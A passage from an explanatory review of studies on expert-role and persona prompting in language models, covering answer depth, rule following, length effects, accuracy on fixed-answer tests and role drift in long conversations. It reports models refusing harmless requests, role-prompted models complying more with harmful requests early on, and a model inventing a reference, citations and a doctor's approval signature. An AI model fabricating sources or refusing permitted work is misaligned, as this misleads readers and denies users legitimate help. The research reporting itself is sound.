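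### Adding detail and breaking a rule

In one pair, the user asks for a brief emergency-department guideline on acute heart failure, and the role is a cardiologist. The answer must contain no commas and start with a title in double angle brackets. Without the role, the model followed both rules but gave generic advice, such as monitoring kidney function. With the role, it covered finer clinical points, such as signs that too little blood is reaching the organs. But it opened with an ordinary heading, failed the rule check and included a reference that Ji and colleagues label as fabricated. Its score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from 5.0 to 3.4.

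In a clearer example, the user asked for a search pattern that finds mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text, again with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model wrote only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a note that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed. It had applied the rule to the pattern but not to the added text, which contained four commas, so the reply failed.

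This fits the results by type of rule, in which compliance fell most for rules that apply throughout the text, such as required keywords, forbidden words and length limits. It fell less for rules about the outer structure, such as titles and section labels, although the cardiologist's answer broke one of these.

Some of the gain in depth may come from models refusing less often. In a third pair, the user asks for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused and scored the minimum of 1.0 for depth and completeness. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study and scored 5.0 on both, but in later turns it supplied unsupported citations and an approval signature from a doctor at a named hospital. The averages combine changes from a refusal to an answer with the much smaller changes from a generic answer to an expert one.

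### How much is due to longer answers

Models wrote more when they had a role, especially the Qwen models. Longer answers have more room for expert detail and for unsupported claims. Ji and colleagues therefore compared only pairs of similar length, and separately used a regression to adjust for length. These are the results for the Qwen models, in points on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | All pairs | Similar length | Adjusted for length |
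|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

The gains in depth and completeness remain significant after the adjustment, but nearly two thirds of the gain in depth disappears. The adjusted gain of 0.36 is close to GPT-5.4's unadjusted gain of 0.39, so the Qwen models' apparent advantage may come largely from writing more.

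The small increase in unsupported specifics disappears. The role seems to cause it by making answers longer, but the unsupported claims are still there for anyone who reads the longer answer. When Ji and colleagues sorted 321 such failures by hand, the most common types were statistics (33%) and named people or institutions (25%).

Answer length does not explain the drop in instruction following. The odds ratio for following a rule was 0.124 before adjusting for length and 0.127 after. Gemini, Claude and GPT also followed fewer rules when given a role, although the role lengthened their answers much less.

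### Expert roles on questions with a right answer

Tests with a fixed answer usually find much smaller effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks, including law questions, logic puzzles and algebra. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject improved accuracy or, more often, made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the more successful models, improved on 37% of tasks with a fairly specialised role, such as an expert in ancient history. Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks with an even narrower role, twice as many as it improved on.

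Irrelevant details had a surprisingly strong effect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models names or favourite colours, using sentences such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". These sentences significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

These figures overstate the effect of a typical name because they use the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. By chance alone, the worst of twelve names could look significantly worse in about a quarter of tasks. But 59% is well above that, and a regression that averaged over the names and colours also found a significant drop. A study that compares a role with no role may therefore partly measure the effect of adding any sentence about identity.

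Relevant details in the profile raised accuracy only slightly. Each additional level of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, raised it by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and each step towards a more specialised expert raised it by 0.8.

A much longer profile doesn't seem to help either. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested professional profiles that describe a scientist's methods, tools and common mistakes, with a median length of about 2,500 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 science questions with the matching profile and with four alternatives. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the matching profile lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points compared with "You are a helpful assistant" (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). It also scored 0.5 points below a one-sentence role and 0.3 points below a profile for an unrelated profession. The result went against the interest of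 Kassis's employer, which makes the profiles.

The profiles also made each answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools and had a limited budget, the model solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. This was mostly because the profile used up part of the budget at every step, so the model ran out of tokens or time more often.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. It reports gains of up to 44 percentage points from combining an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. On algebra problems, Gemma 3 12B scored 67.3% with the combined prompt and 23.2% with the instruction alone.

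However, the algebra problems have five options, so guessing would score 20%. The same model scored 85% on school arithmetic without a role, so it was probably not guessing at algebra. The automatic check searched each reply for a suitable letter, and it may have missed or misread many of the answers the model gave without a role. If so, the role mainly changed the format of the reply. On a science quiz, the same model's score fell from 85.4% with neither a role nor the instruction to 51.4% with the role prompt. Other models gained less on the algebra problems, and some lost accuracy.

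### Why open-ended tests find more

A role gives the model no new facts about the subject. In a multiple-choice question, the right option is the same whoever answers, so a role can help only if it leads the model to use knowledge or reasoning it would not otherwise use. But a request for a brief guideline has many acceptable answers and doesn't specify whether the reader is a patient or a specialist. The role suggests which reader to write for, and the model gives a more technical answer, so a judge that looks for expert depth finds more of it.

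Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, measured both kinds of quality in the same answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions with and without a role, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Role | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
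| Detailed role chosen to suit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The average hardly changed because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancelled out. The best choice depended on the question. Answers to requests for advice, for example about chest pain, scored slightly higher with the detailed role, at 4.40 against 4.38. Answers to requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, scored higher with no role, at 4.44 against 4.32.

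A role can improve a model's performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that a short expert role lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks, long roles raised the judged scores in five of eight categories, including writing and science, and lowered them in mathematics, coding and the humanities. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format that the judge preferred, not to added knowledge.

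It is unclear how much of the gain in depth depends on naming a profession, because Ji and colleagues did not test a prompt that simply asked for a detailed answer suitable for specialists. Such a prompt might produce the same depth.

A role can also have large effects on tests with fixed answers when it changes which way a model leans in doubtful cases. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, see an ordinary doctor or seek emergency care. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency-department cases and lowered it by about 10 on routine ones. A general shift towards recommending emergency care would produce both results without any improvement in medical judgement. When the two settings were combined, the effects largely cancelled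 out.

### Roles in long conversations

Ji and colleagues' conversations lasted at most five turns. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations of more than 100 turns. The roles they assigned were eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, so the results may not apply fully to professions. They tested seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared each with the same model without a role.

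Each model held two kinds of conversation: an interview about the character's life and opinions, and a series of ordinary requests from real users, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers stated the role once, at the start. To measure gradual changes, they cut each conversation at ten points from beginning to end and asked the same test questions after each cut. This let them test histories of different lengths without generating thousands of long conversations.

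The models gradually lost their roles, becoming less consistent with the character's background and style and more likely to mention being an AI. This happened faster with ordinary requests than in interviews, perhaps because each new task drew attention away from the character. Even the longest conversation was well within every model's limit, so the models did not run out of space.

The replies also became more like those of the plain baseline. The researchers identified combinations of words that distinguished replies with a role from replies without one, such as "Gaston" with "fights" for the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. By the end, the number of these combinations had fallen by 41%.

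At the start of a conversation, models with a role followed general instructions less well than the baseline. In interviews, this gap closed as the role faded. With ordinary requests, answer quality first rose and then fell, but the baseline also declined in the later turns, so a long conversation can reduce quality even without a role. On a separate test with strict response rules, models with a role were less accurate than the baseline at most points, which agrees with Ji and colleagues' main finding.

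Safety changed in a similar way. At first, models with a role were more likely than the baseline both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As conversations went on, they refused more harmful requests and came closer to the baseline, but in interviews they also refused more harmless requests. A safety test that uses only the first reply could therefore mislead in either direction.

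Larger models kept their roles better and had smaller gaps in instruction following, but the gaps were still significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash.
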